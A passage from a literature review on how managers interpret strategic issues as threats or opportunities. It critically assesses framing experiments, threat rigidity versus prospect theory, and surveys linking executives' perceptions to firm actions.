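The effect of information diversity makes threat rigidity look more worrying. Staw and his co-authors argued that people under threat consult fewer sources. If having fewer kinds of information also makes an issue look more threatening, an alarmed committee could become more alarmed without any new bad news. Nobody in either study traced such a spiral from beginning to end, so it remains a guess.

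The direction of cause is also uncertain. Managers decided for themselves how long to search, and someone who is becoming worried has good reason to keep looking. Following the same people over time helps because it shows changes in perception, not just differences between calm and anxious managers, but growing worry could still have caused the longer search. Randomly assigning managers to search for two or ten hours would be a better test.

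The finding about opportunities suggests that patient analysis may not reveal an issue's upside. It also supports Jackson and Dutton's view that perceptions of threat and opportunity are separate. If they were ends of one scale, managers who saw more threat would have had to see less opportunity.

### Who is looking at the issue

Managers also disagree when they have the same facts. Barreto and Patient (2013), in *Toward a theory of intraorganizational attention based on desirability and feasibility factors*, asked why managers in a single firm attend to different aspects of the same outside shock. They drew partly on construal level theory, the psychological idea that people think about distant events in terms of how desirable they are and about close ones in terms of how feasible it is to deal with them.

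Managers farther from where the shock hit paid more attention to the opportunities it presented and less to the threats. So did managers who already believed the firm could deal with it. The effects of distance and perceived capability depended on each other, and a manager's experience in the area changed how much perceived capability mattered.

The head of the old product line will probably see the new technology as a threat, while the head of another division sees it as an opportunity. This disagreement does not mean that either is biased. The head of the product line may know which customers have already asked about the technology, and may also lose their job because of it. The other executive has less to lose and may have a better view of what the firm could do elsewhere. They are also partly judging different things, since an opportunity for the firm can be a threat to a department.

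These results suggest that headquarters staff who draft a memo about a shock should be more inclined to call it an "opportunity" if they are further from it than the people it affects. The senior executives who read the memo may also be far from the shock, so there may be nobody who handles the memo close enough to object.

Evidence on strategy and personality is weaker. *An investigation of the effects of organizational factors and personal characteristics*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, asked 36 top executives in the metalworking machinery industry for their opinions of flexible manufacturing systems, which combined computers and robots and were just becoming available. This was a good design because all the executives were judging the same real development. Their views were related to the firm's strategy, some aspects of its structure and some of their own characteristics,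 but only at "close-to-significant levels". Some combinations of strategy and structure went with a more optimistic view, but this result was not significant either. Measurement problems prevented any analysis of locus of control, the extent to which people believe they determine what happens to them.

These factors may still matter. With 36 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But it tested fourteen hypotheses, and with that many, some near misses will occur by chance, so the dissertation gives only a weak hint that the factors matter.

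Later research has studied many more sources of difference. Teixeira and colleagues list studies that connect the interpretation of strategic issues with locus of control, the diversity of the top management team, the firm's identity and resources, national culture and the intensity of competition. The list gives little indication of how large any of the effects are, or how many would remain if somebody measured them all at once.

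### From perception to action

Almost all of this evidence concerns what managers think about an issue, and a manager who sees the technology as a threat might buy it, fight it or do nothing. Gooding went furthest in connecting interpretation to action. At the end of his scenario, managers rated eleven possible corporate strategies, from concentrating on the existing business to liquidating it. The facts they had read influenced their interpretations, which in turn influenced the strategies they recommended. So managers' interpretations seem to shape their decisions, not just follow them. Still, recommending that an imaginary firm sell a division has no real consequences, and surveys of what real firms did are a better test.

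Scenarios also differ from working life because the researcher has already picked out the relevant facts. Managers in a firm have to find them, and often get them from colleagues who want a particular decision. In the 1988 experiment, the researchers changed how readers saw an issue by choosing what to tell them about it. A colleague who writes up an issue for managers may be able to do the same without labeling it a threat or an opportunity.

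### Issues open to either label

The label is nearly fixed when the facts point clearly to a gain or a loss, as with the factory fire. Figures can also settle a label that had seemed open. In the running example, neither option can leave the product line earning more than it does today, and a manager who notices this will probably see a threat however the memo introduces the issue. A few weeks earlier, when the firm knew only that the technology might take some customers and bring in others, either label would have been defensible. Drafters therefore have the most freedom to choose a label in the first paper about an issue, before anyone has worked out what it is worth.

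Issues with conflicting dimensions, such as the expiring patent, are easier to classify than they seem. Gooding's results suggest that managers give a lot of weight to gain or loss, so most would probably see the expiry as a threat, even though a writer who stresses control could call it an opportunity to renew the product range. By the same reasoning, the windfall from cheaper raw materials will look like an opportunity.

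Managers can see even a crisis as an opportunity. Managers in the 1988 study associated the word "crisis" only with threats, but Meyer found a hospital administrator who treated a strike as a "good experiment". In *Toward an understanding of when executives see crisis as opportunity*, Brockner and James (2008) proposed factors that might lead executives to this view, but noted that relatively little was known about when it happens.

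Issues are most open to either label when they show real signs of both gain and loss and there are no reliable figures. The threat bias makes managers lean toward "threat" in these cases, but the label also depends on who is reading. An executive from another division who trusts the firm's engineers may readily accept a memo that calls a new technology an opportunity, while the head of the old product line is more likely to question the memo's source.

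## Experiments that change only the wording of an issue

Several researchers have run experiments much like the comparison of the two memos about the new technology. They gave randomly chosen groups the same facts and payoffs in different words. A drafter who reports the facts honestly can change little except the wording, so these experiments come closest to showing what that wording can achieve.

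Some researchers changed the outcomes from gains to losses, while others changed the description of the issue from opportunity to threat. These are different changes, and they can have opposite effects on people's decisions.

### How far gain and loss wording moves people

The usual benchmark is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants read that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group read that the first program would save 200 people and that the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that the first program would let 400 people die, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

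Gooding reports that when the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain program and 28 per cent gambled. When they were described as deaths, 78 per cent gambled. The change in wording raised the share who gambled by 50 percentage points and made the odds of gambling about nine times as high. The shift is in the direction that the prospect theory calculation predicts.

In both versions, however, a disease is about to kill 600 people, which is a clear threat. The group that read about lives saved faced this threat too, and most of its members chose the safe option. Because the threat was the same for everyone, the experiment can't show what a threat or opportunity label does.

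A drafter is also unlikely to see a difference as large as fifty points. In Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risk, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. If half of all readers would otherwise gamble, that means about 44 per cent gamble under one wording and 56 per cent under the other. This 12-point difference is roughly a quarter of the one in the disease problem, and the average includes studies that changed more than the wording.

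The effect may be smaller still when the stakes are money. Heilman and Miclea worded equivalent options as gains or as losses in problems about health, finance, and nature and objects. They found framing effects for every subject except finance. The effect also varied between problems on the same subject, so a null result for a few financial problems doesn't rule out an effect in others. Still, the running example, which is about a product line's earnings, resembles the financial problems much more than the disease problem.

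Researchers have found effects of wording in management tasks, though. Huber, Neale and Northcraft (1987) asked students to choose job applicants to interview. According to Gooding, students who thought of the task as accepting applicants chose fewer than those who thought of it as rejecting them, but only when the researchers drew attention to the costs of selection. A similar change in a memo would be to ask "Which of these projects should we fund?" instead of "Which of these projects should we drop?"

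In an experiment by Davis and Bobko (1986), participants decided how much money to give a job-training program that was not doing well. Some read that it had placed 39 per cent of its trainees in jobs, and others that it had failed to place 61 per cent. Those who read the negative version showed the pattern found in earlier escalation research, in which people keep paying for a failing project, while those who read the positive version did not. This fits the prospect theory account of failing projects.

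Bateman and Zeithaml (1989) told some participants that an earlier investment had failed and others that it had succeeded, then described the prospects of further investment as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. Participants invested the most when they had heard that the earlier investment failed and then read about the chance of success. If negative wording always encouraged risk, those who read about the chance of failure should have invested the most.

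Davis and Bobko varied the description of what had already happened, which could affect whether people felt they were behind. Bateman and Zeithaml varied the description of the next investment's prospects, which could affect how attractive the gamble looked. Someone who feels behind and finds the gamble attractive has two reasons to take it. Writing "threat" or "opportunity" at the top of a memo could have either effect.

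### Whether a threat is a loss

Highhouse and Yüce (1996), in *Perspectives, Perceptions, and Risk-Taking Behavior*, tested whether threat and opportunity are just other names for loss and gain. In their Experiment 1, with 244 participants, people who faced losses tended to see the gamble as an opportunity.

The gamble's payoffs help explain this result. In the loss version of the memo about the product line, option A loses 50 million a year for certain. Option B is the only way to keep the full 100 million, so a committee that regards the new technology as a threat can still regard B as an opportunity. A committee that reads the gain version may see B as a threat to the 50 million it could secure with A.

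People can therefore apply both labels to one case, "threat" to the issue and "opportunity" to an option. If a researcher asks only "Is this a threat or an opportunity?", participants have to guess whether "this" means the issue or the option. Similarly, a drafter who writes "This is a strategic threat" about an issue hasn't told the committee how to think about the risky option.

In Experiment 2, Highhouse and Yüce described the same gain and loss problems as threats or as opportunities. Highhouse and Paese (1996), in *Problem Domain and Prospect Frame*, also crossed the two kinds of wording. They called the threat or opportunity wording the "problem domain" and the gain or loss wording the "prospect frame".

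Crossing the two produces four versions of the memo. The table shows which option each kind of wording would favor under two assumptions about how the label works.

| Version of the memo | Gain or loss wording favors | Label favors, if "threat" acts like a loss | Label favors, if "threat" makes the gamble look dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Threat", outcomes as gains | A (certain) | B (gamble) | A |
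| "Threat", outcomes as losses | B | B | A |
| "Opportunity", outcomes as gains | A | A | B |
| "Opportunity", outcomes as losses | B | A | B |

If the word "threat" affects people the way a loss does, people who read "threat" with the outcomes worded as losses should gamble most. If it makes the gamble look dangerous, people who read "opportunity" with the outcomes worded as losses should gamble most. Some studies might compare only a threat worded as losses with an opportunity worded as gains. The effects of the label and the outcome wording would then add together in the first case but work against each other in the second, where the researcher might conclude that wording has no effect.

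Xie and Wang (2003), in *Risk Perception and Risky Choice*, used managerial decision problems and found that opportunity wording raised risk taking and threat wording lowered it. If participants had read "threat" as "loss", the effect should have gone the other way.

A threat usually involves a possible loss, but in these experiments the word "threat" didn't reliably make people choose as if they were already facing one. Researchers who cite the disease problem as evidence that a "threat" label encourages risk assume that the label has the same effect as describing outcomes as losses, which the experiments on labels contradict.

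Threatened participants chose the safer option, which seems to fit threat rigidity better than prospect theory. But caution in an experiment like this is weak evidence for rigidity, because a participant choosing alone between two options on a page has little information to ignore and no routine to fall back on.

### What carries the effect

Xie and Wang claimed that the wording changes how much opportunity or threat people perceive, and that this perception then changes their choice. To support this mediation claim, a researcher has to show that the wording changes perception, that perception predicts choice among people who read the same wording, and that the effect of the wording shrinks once perception is held constant.

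Suppose 100 people read each version of an issue. Of those who read the opportunity version, 75 perceive an opportunity and 25 a threat, and the numbers are reversed for the threat version. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people who perceive an opportunity gamble, as do 40 per cent of those who perceive a threat. Then 55 people gamble after reading the opportunity version (45 + 10) and 45 after reading the threat version (15 + 30). The wording produces a difference of 10 percentage points, but this difference disappears among people with the same perception.

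If this is right, a label that does not change how the reader sees the issue will not change the decision. The head of the old product line, who is sure that the technology is a threat, would choose the same option after reading either memo. Researchers could then also learn a lot about a label by asking readers how they see the issue, which is much easier than waiting for a decision.

Xie and Wang randomly assigned the wording but not how participants perceived the situation. Some participants may have called it an opportunity because they already liked the gamble. Optimistic people might also be more likely both to see opportunities and to take gambles, so perception would predict choice even if it didn't influence choice. Mediation analysis can't easily rule out either explanation.

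Better evidence would come from changing how people perceive an issue without changing its wording, then checking whether their choices change too. Highhouse et al. (1996) did something close to this in *Contrast Effects on Strategic-Issue Framing*. They kept the wording of an ambiguous issue the same and changed what people read before it. In their first experiment, 176 participants read about several clear business threats or several clear business opportunities and then described the issue. Those who had read about opportunities described it as a threat, while those who had read about threats did not find it threatening.

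A second experiment, with 185 participants, produced the same contrast with only one earlier scenario. It presented the scenario and the issue either one after the other or side by side. In a third, with 72 participants, the contrast extended to people's intentions and behavior. This supports Xie and Wang's general idea that perceptions matter for action, because the perception changed while the description of the issue stayed the same. It doesn't confirm the direction of the effect, since "intentions and behavior" covers more than the choice between a sure thing and a gamble.

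The contrast effect is also a practical problem for drafters. If an agenda includes three very favorable opportunities, a fourth, ambiguous item may look like a threat, however its first line is worded. The person who orders the papers may have as much influence as their writers, possibly without realizing it.

The label might also affect decisions through mood, because the word "threat" might make people anxious. Mittal and Ross (1998), in *The Impact of Positive and Negative Affect and Issue Framing*, studied mood and issue framing together, and treated how people interpreted an issue and how much risk they took as separate outcomes. This separation is sensible because a manager may accept that an issue is a threat and still choose the same option. Research on emotion and risk taking has produced results in both directions, so knowing that a memo worried a committee would not tell us whether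 the committee would take more risk or less.

### When the options show only one side

Xie and Wang's wordings gave only the positive side or only the negative side of the options. This can reverse a framing effect even without the words "threat" and "opportunity", so it is a less interesting explanation of their result.

In the memo about the product line, a drafter could write either "Option B has an even chance of earning 100 million a year" or "Option B has an even chance of earning nothing." Both are true, and a reader can work out either one from the other, but the first makes the gamble sound attractive and the second makes it sound reckless. If the first appears in the opportunity memo and the second in the threat memo, people will probably gamble more after reading the opportunity memo. Prospect theory's reversal requires readers to see both outcomes of the gamble and measure them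 from a reference point, but each of these sentences states only one outcome.

The disease problem has a milder version of the same flaw. One group reads that the certain program "will save 200 people" but not that 400 will die, while the other group reads only about the 400 deaths. Both groups read both possible outcomes of the gamble.

Earlier studies had suggested that framing effects arise only when the descriptions of the options don't match across the gain and loss frames. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested how much this mismatch matters, using 81 variants of framing problems and samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the options include only positive information, only negative information or both. Mismatched descriptions explain some of the effect of gain and loss wording,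 but not all of it.

Xie and Wang's experiment is good evidence that a positive description of a case can encourage risk, but poor evidence about the effect of the word "opportunity" alone. To test the word, a researcher would state what every option keeps and loses in both versions, for example "Option A will keep 50 million of the 100 million the line earns today and lose the other 50 million", and change only the label. A committee whose papers always gave both sides might respond to a label much less than the participants in these experiments did.

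Gooding describes an experiment in which Levin, Johnson, Russo and Deldin (1985) withheld either the probability or the size of the reward. Without the probability, people rated positively worded problems lower than with complete information, and negatively worded problems higher. When the size of the reward was missing, the wording made no difference. People may fill in a middling guess for unknown odds, which would make good prospects look worse and bad ones look better. If so, a drafter who calls the technology an opportunity but gives no odds for its success loses part of the benefit of the positive wording.

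### What the reader is trying to achieve

The effect of a frame also depends on the reader's goal. *Framing the frame* describes a person whose goal conflicts with any change in a quantity, up or down. This person responds the same way whether the problem describes a gain or a loss. When the goal is unclear, the wording can help determine it. McCaffery and Baron (2004) found that people used different principles to analyze questions about taxation depending on the wording, which could even reverse their preferences.

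Strategic issues often leave the goal unclear, so managers may infer it from the label. A committee that reads "opportunity" may take its goal to be a share of a growing market. Settling for 50 million a year then looks like giving up on that goal, and option B becomes attractive. A committee that reads "threat" may aim to preserve the product line, which option A does for certain. This would produce Xie and Wang's pattern even if every option were described in full, and the explanation doesn't assume anything about how people value losses.

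A threat or opportunity label may have little or no effect when the memo already gives the committee a goal, for example by beginning with "Our aim is to keep this line profitable for ten years". As far as I can tell, none of the experiments on threat and opportunity wording tested this, although it would take only one extra sentence in each version.

### Students, managers and experience

Most of these experiments used students as participants. That matters if experience teaches managers to look past the wording, and some evidence suggests that it does.

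Gooding describes an experiment in which James Fredrickson (1985) added paragraphs to a business case to present the situation as either a "problem" or an "opportunity", then asked readers what process they would use to make the decision. MBA students who read about a problem recommended more comprehensive planning and more participation by outsiders. This result conflicts with Dutton and Jackson's later prediction that opportunities would bring in more people, although "problem" is a milder word than "threat".

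When Fredrickson gave the case to upper-middle-level executives, the wording made no significant difference to what they recommended, even though a check showed that they saw the situation as the paragraphs described it. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a label affects decisions once it has changed perception.

Tjosvold (1984) did find an effect on managers. He gave them three simulated cases whose wording presented the situation as a crisis, a challenge or a minor issue. Those who read about a crisis were less open to input from subordinates than those who read about a challenge. Perhaps "crisis" is strong enough to affect managers when "problem" isn't. Neither he nor Fredrickson measured risk taking, so their results concern only whom managers consult.

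*Social-Organizational Knowledge and Managerial Decision-Making* compares executives and students on a choice about saving lives. The endangered group contained varying numbers of strangers and people close to the decision maker. When more of the group were close to them, executives took more risk to save everyone, while students' choices did not change. The paper concludes that experience in organizations helps managers become immune to verbal framing and attend to valid information about the status quo.

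Executives are probably not immune to wording. Gooding notes that Tversky and Kahneman's positive and negative frames affected experts as well as novices, and he suspects that Fredrickson's null result came from the particular actions Fredrickson asked about. Executives also differ from students in age, wealth and the kind of person who takes the job, so experience may not explain a difference between the groups. Still, the size of a wording effect among students is better treated as a likely overestimate of its size among executives.

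### How small an effect these studies could detect

The small samples limit how precisely these experiments can estimate the size of the effect. If Highhouse and Yüce had split their 244 participants into two equal groups and about half of them had gambled, the groups would have had to differ by about 13 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. A test like that would miss an effect of about 12 points, Kühberger's average, about half the time. With 72 participants, as in the third experiment by Highhouse et al., the groups would have to differ by about 23 points on a yes-or-no choice to reach significance.

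Small studies that report an effect tend to report a large one, and a repeat will probably find a smaller one. A small study can also miss an effect that is large enough to matter to a firm. If the label changed the decision of one committee in fifteen, that would matter to a company that makes hundreds of such decisions, but an experiment would need well over a thousand participants to detect it reliably.

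### One choice, with no one to object

Participants made one choice about an imaginary case, and it had no consequences for them. An executive who picks the gamble may have to defend it to the board for years. That could lead the executive to read the figures more carefully or to choose whatever is easiest to defend, so it isn't obvious whether real consequences would make the wording matter more or less.

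An experiment with a single choice also can't show whether a label loses its effect with repeated use. If a drafter calls every issue an opportunity, the committee will presumably stop noticing the word. The contrast effect could be worse for the drafter, because a run of real opportunities can make the next doubtful case look like a threat.

Participants in these experiments also read only one version of the issue, and no one else described it to them differently. In a firm, the sales director may call the technology a threat just after the engineers have called it an opportunity. The second experiment by Highhouse et al. comes closest to this because it presented issues side by side, but participants compared two different issues, not two accounts of the same one.

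A simple test would add a third group that reads both memos in random order. If their choices matched those of people who read the facts without a label, one dissenting colleague would be enough to cancel the effect of the drafter's label. If the memo read first still had more influence, a dissenting memo would offer less protection.

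## Experiments that change the event or the payoffs

In another group of experiments, researchers changed the firm's situation as well as its description. For example, one participant might read that a new law will shrink a company's market, and another that the law will expand it. If the two choose differently, they may be responding to the different facts rather than to the label. These experiments therefore measure how people respond to being threatened, but they can't isolate the effect of the word "threat".

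These experiments are still relevant to labels. If the word "threat" works by making readers feel threatened, it should push decisions in the same direction as a real threat, though probably less far. But that direction differs between experiments.

### Six companies under threat or opportunity

Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, report two online experiments from the non-profit Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM). Each experiment recruited 150 members of the American public through Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants. Every participant read six business scenarios from six industries. Each scenario described a setting, an event arising from a change in legislation, demand or competition, and a possible innovation. The researchers wrote a threat version and an opportunity version of each scenario. Participants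 read three threats and three opportunities in random order, and decided each time whether the company should innovate.

In the first experiment, participants chose to innovate in 72 per cent of the opportunities and 65 per cent of the threats. In the second, the figures were 77 and 58 per cent. The gap in the first experiment is weak evidence on its own, because it was only 0.18 standard deviations (p = .026) and the researchers had calculated that their sample could reliably detect effects of 0.23 or more. The gap in the second was 0.46 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

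Zürn and his co-authors call this the first experimental evidence that threats cause rigidity. "Rigidity" is a strong word, since even threatened participants chose the innovation more than half the time. As in the wording experiments, participants decided alone, so the results can't show whether threat narrows information or tightens control.

### Relative risk and anticipated regret

The working paper's first explanation is about whether innovating or doing nothing looks riskier. A company that does nothing gets the consequences of the event, E. A company that innovates gets E + I − c, where I is the uncertain return on the innovation and c is its known cost. If E and I are independent, the innovation's share of the total variance is Var(I) / (Var(E) + Var(I)). Suppose the innovation has a variance of 4, and the event has a variance of 4 if it is an opportunity and 12 if it is a threat.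 The innovation then accounts for half of the variance under opportunity and a quarter under threat, so it should seem relatively less risky under threat.

Participants judged innovating to be the more uncertain option in 74 per cent of the opportunities and 66 per cent of the threats. Zürn and colleagues argue that this difference helps to reconcile threat rigidity with prospect theory. People facing losses seek risk, but this doesn't lead them to innovate if innovation no longer looks like the risky option.

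The shift in perceived risk is much too small to reverse prospect theory's prediction of more innovation under threat. If everyone followed a crude version of the theory, choosing the more uncertain option under threat and the less uncertain one under opportunity, they would innovate in 66 per cent of the threats and 26 per cent of the opportunities. Without the shift, the figure for threats would have been 74 per cent. The main difficulty for prospect theory is that participants innovated in 72 per cent of the opportunities, although they usually thought innovating was the more uncertain choice.

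The model also assumes that threats are harder to predict than opportunities. This assumption rests on Dutton and Jackson's claim that managers feel less control over threats, but a firm can have no control over something entirely predictable, such as a law that takes effect next January. If the two uncertainties were independent, innovating would always be the more uncertain option. Participants disagreed with this in about a third of the threats, perhaps because they saw the innovation as protection. For example, a carmaker's electric model may sell best when sales of its petrol cars collapse. In that case, building it makes the firm's future less uncertain.

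The second explanation is regret. Earlier research suggests that people expect to regret a failed action more than inaction, because it is easier to imagine having left things alone than to imagine an innovation that never happened. If losses also hurt more than gains please, a failed innovation should seem especially regrettable to a company already under threat. In the second experiment, participants rated how proud they would feel if they innovated and succeeded, and how much regret they would feel if they failed. They expected more regret under threat, but their expected pride did not differ significantly.

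However, regret explains very little of the gap. In a statistical model of the individual choices, the odds of innovating under threat were about 40 per cent of the odds under opportunity. Holding regret constant raised this to about 41 per cent, and the coefficient shrank by less than 3 per cent, from −0.926 to −0.901. The working paper calls this a "partial mediation" but says it can't confirm that regret plays a causal role. The researchers also never asked how much participants would regret doing nothing, so their claim that threat widens the difference between the two regrets is based on a measure of only one.

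The authors suggest that asking about regret just before the decision enlarged the effect of threat in the second experiment. The gap grew from 7 to 19 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. But if the question had simply made people worry about failure, they should have innovated less in both conditions, whereas they innovated less under threat and slightly more under opportunity. The question about pride may have encouraged them in the good scenarios, or the question about uncertainty may have shrunk the gap in the first experiment. An experiment in which some participants decided before answering any questions would help distinguish these explanations.

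### Top managers and the public

NIM had already published a study with a very different result. In *How the Past and the Present Shape Decisions for the Future*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2023) put a similar question to three groups of 400 people: members of the public, people with some management experience, and US-based senior managers (top executives and their direct reports) from companies in the Forbes 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

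Participants read that the company's previous innovation had succeeded or failed, then decided whether it should innovate again in the face of an opportunity or a threat. This time the options had stated payoffs. In the opportunity version, not innovating brought a safe, medium-sized payoff, while innovating could bring a larger one or nothing. The threat version used the same numbers as losses. With the running example's figures, participants would choose between a certain gain of 50 million and an even chance of gaining 100 million or nothing, or between a certain loss of 50 million and an even chance of losing 100 million or nothing. Their choice also affected their own earnings.

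The company in the threat version can at best break even, so these versions describe different outcomes, unlike the memo's gain and loss wordings.

The less experienced participants innovated more often under threat than under opportunity, as prospect theory predicts, while the top managers innovated "drastically less". The report describes these results and includes two charts, but its text gives no percentages for either result. NIM's *How Do Risk Perception and Past Experience Shape Innovation*, a summary of the study, says that threat only slightly strengthened the public's preference for innovation, while the report says that the less experienced participants innovated significantly more often. Both can be true, because a gap of roughly 9 points would be statistically significant if half of the 400 members of the public read each version and about 70 per cent of them innovated.

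A previous failure also made the top managers less willing to innovate. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson had similarly found that people take more risk with money after a gain and less after a loss, which they called the house money effect. According to the summary, the public preferred to innovate whatever had happened before. The top managers were more cautious than the other groups overall, and the difference was largest when either the past or the present looked bad.

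Loss aversion can't explain why threatened managers chose the certain loss, because no outcome in the threat version is a gain. They may have disliked either risk or change. The design can't distinguish the two because innovating was always the risky option. In another version, the company could change its business model for a guaranteed result or carry on with an uncertain one. Managers who disliked change would carry on, while those who disliked risk would change the model.

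The 2024 working paper acknowledges that its participants were not managers, but states that there is no prior reason to expect professionals to respond differently to threats and opportunities. The top managers in the 2023 study did respond differently. They might not in the six scenarios, where the public was already more cautious under threat, but nobody seems to have tested those scenarios on executives.

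### Scandinavian managers and unequal payoffs

*Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) also reports that managers change less under threat. The participants in its online experiment were middle managers, top managers and chief executives at Norwegian firms. The researchers approached 385 managers, of whom 134 took part, and analyzed responses from 95 after removing outliers and unfinished answers.

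Each manager picked at least two outside changes that their own firm had faced, such as new technology or shifting customer preferences. For each, they read four scenarios, two with potential gains and two with potential losses, and chose how to adapt. They could do nothing or choose from six kinds of change, including new prices, different products and a reorganization. They made 4.76 changes on average in the gain scenarios and 3.45 in the loss scenarios, a large and clearly significant difference. The paper takes this as support for threat rigidity over prospect theory.

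The payoffs give a simpler explanation. In the least risky scenario, doing nothing brought a certain gain of 50 units, while any change brought an uncertain gain that the paper puts at an "expected" 80. In the riskiest scenario, doing nothing brought a certain loss of 50, while any change brought an expected loss of 125. If "expected" means the average, a manager who cared only about averages would change in the first case and do nothing in the second, whether or not they felt threatened.

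Prospect theory makes the same prediction. If the expected gain of 80 is an even chance of 160 or nothing, it is worth 43.5 on the value function used earlier, against 31.3 for the certain gain of 50, so the manager changes. If the expected loss of 125 is an even chance of losing 250 or nothing, it is worth −145, against −70.4 for the certain loss of 50, so the manager does nothing. People who face losses will accept a gamble that is slightly worse on average than the sure thing, but not one that is two and a half times as bad. At least in these two scenarios, the experiment can't distinguish between the theories.

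The number of changes is also an odd measure of risk. According to the paper, the payoffs depended on whether a manager made any change, so selecting six changes was the same gamble as selecting one.

Managers who scored high on emotionality, a personality trait that includes anxiety and a tendency to worry, made fewer changes in the gain scenarios. The trait accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in those changes. It had no significant relationship with changes in the loss scenarios, so it doesn't explain why the managers did less when they faced losses. The paper suggests that firms might avoid putting highly emotional people in top management teams, but 4 per cent of the variation in hypothetical choices is weak evidence for that.

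*Risk framing and business model adaptation*, an earlier version of this work by Aarøen and Selart, described the managers as responding to how risk was "framed". The scenarios differed in what the firm stood to gain or lose, but readers could easily take that description as evidence about wording.

### Judging people with radical ideas

Threat may affect a decision before anyone chooses between options, by changing whose ideas managers take seriously. Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival*, using two experiments with 410 and 565 participants, who had managed people for an average of eight or nine years. Participants read about an employee and rated the employee's performance on a five-point scale. For some, the employee showed radical creativity (ideas that break with how the company works), and for others, incremental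 creativity (small improvements).

The researchers also changed the event the company faced. In the first experiment, the company's own innovation had failed in the high-threat version. In the second, a competitor's new product had succeeded in the high-threat version and failed in the low-threat version.

| Threat to the company | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Own innovation: employee with more radical ideas | 4.19 | 3.31 |
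| Own innovation: employee with fewer radical ideas | 4.17 | 3.64 |
| Competitor's product: employee with more radical ideas | 3.95 | 3.67 |
| Competitor's product: employee with fewer radical ideas | 4.05 | 3.88 |

Managers rated employees with radical ideas lower mainly when the company was under threat. The extra penalty under threat was about a third of a point in the first experiment and a tenth of a point in the second, and both only just reached significance (p = .032 and .044). Incremental creativity made no such difference in the main analyses, so the managers weren't rejecting new ideas in general.

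This is closer to the original theory than a choice about innovation is, because discounting people with unfamiliar ideas is one way for an organization to narrow its information. But the managers may have had good reasons to do so, since a company whose own innovation has just failed has learned something about the risk of bold ideas and may be unable to afford another failure. The larger penalty in that experiment also fits poorly with the 1981 account of groups, which predicts that control loosens when people blame the threat on their own organization. However, each manager rated an employee alone, so the experiment is only a loose test of that prediction.

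### Why the public responded in opposite ways

In NIM, members of the public who faced a threat became less willing to innovate in the six scenarios but more willing in the study with stated payoffs. The two designs differ in several ways, and some of these differences explain the reversal better than others.

| Experiment | What a threatened firm gets if it does nothing | What it gets if it innovates | More innovation under |
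|---|---|---|---|
| Six scenarios, public | Uncertain | Uncertain | Opportunity |
| Stated payoffs, public | A certain loss | A larger loss or none | Threat |
| Stated payoffs, top managers | A certain loss | A larger loss or none | Opportunity |

The regret question is the easiest explanation to rule out. The working paper's first experiment didn't include it, and participants still innovated less under threat. The question may have enlarged the gap in the second experiment, but it can't have reversed the direction.

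The payoffs are the most likely cause. In prospect theory, people gamble to escape a certain loss. In the 2023 study, a threatened company that did nothing was sure to lose money. The working paper mentions no payoffs in the six scenarios, and participants judged doing nothing to be the more uncertain option in 34 per cent of the threats. Someone who reads that a competitor has entered the market can hope that the competitor will fail, and so do nothing without accepting any loss. This explanation would be easy to test by adding a certain loss to the threat versions of the six scenarios and checking whether the public then gambles.

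Differences in the stories may contribute. An innovation that answers a threat often only restores what the company had, while one that exploits an opportunity brings something new, so the same product might seem less attractive in the threat version. Participants in the second experiment evaluated each innovation and rated how much control they perceived. Those ratings could have shown whether this happened, but the working paper doesn't report them. Each participant also saw threats and opportunities mixed together, and the contrast may have made the threats seem worse. The company's history of success or failure, which appeared only in the 2023 study, is a less likely cause because it made little difference to the public.

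Money could also matter, because participants' earnings depended on their decision in the 2023 study, while the choices in the working paper were hypothetical. The report doesn't explain how someone could lose money in the threat version. If participants began with a sum and could only keep or lose it, some may have thought of it as a gain rather than a loss.

None of this explains why the top managers, who read the same payoffs as the public, shifted their choices in the opposite direction. Some management experience doesn't seem to be enough to cause this, since the report groups people who had some with the less experienced participants. Perhaps senior managers think about the company's survival when they read about losses, as March and Shapira proposed, while other people think about breaking even. That would also fit the managers' caution after a past failure. Or they may prefer the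 choice that is easier to defend, since a board can blame the market for a certain loss but will probably blame the executive for a failed gamble. The payment may also have meant much less to a senior executive than to a member of the public. NIM's study measured neither fear for the company's survival nor fear of blame, so it can't show which of these explanations, if any, is right.

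## Surveys linking labels to what firms did

Participants in the experiments did not have to live with their decisions. Researchers have also studied real firms by asking executives how they interpreted an issue their firm faced and comparing the answers with what the firm did. The firms' actions cost real money, but the researchers could not randomly assign which executives saw a threat.

When survey researchers write that an executive "labeled" an issue a threat, they usually mean that the executive described it to them that way, not that a memo used the word. These studies therefore link perception to action, but they don't show how much a label changes perception.

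### Threats to control and threats to resources

Of these surveys, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* best separates threat rigidity from prospect theory, because Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber treated losing control and losing resources as different threats. They also distinguished internally directed actions, such as cutting a budget, from externally directed ones, such as launching a product, entering a market or buying a rival.

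Applying each theory to its own dimension gives four predictions:

| What managers perceive | Theory | Predicted response | Did the results fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Threat rigidity | Internal and conservative | Yes |
| Likely loss of resources | Prospect theory | External and riskier | Yes |
| Gain of control | Threat rigidity, reversed | External and riskier | No |
| Likely gain of resources | Prospect theory | Internal and conservative | No |

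Dutton and Jackson had expected threats to turn managers inwards. The 2001 results suggest that only some threats do. If a researcher had combined both kinds into one "threat" score, the firms that turned inwards would have offset those that turned outwards, and threat might have seemed to have no effect on direction.

Whether an action is internal or external is an imperfect measure of its risk, though, since replacing every machine in the factory is an internal action and could bankrupt the firm. The results are better evidence about whether managers act inside or outside the firm than about how much risk they accept.

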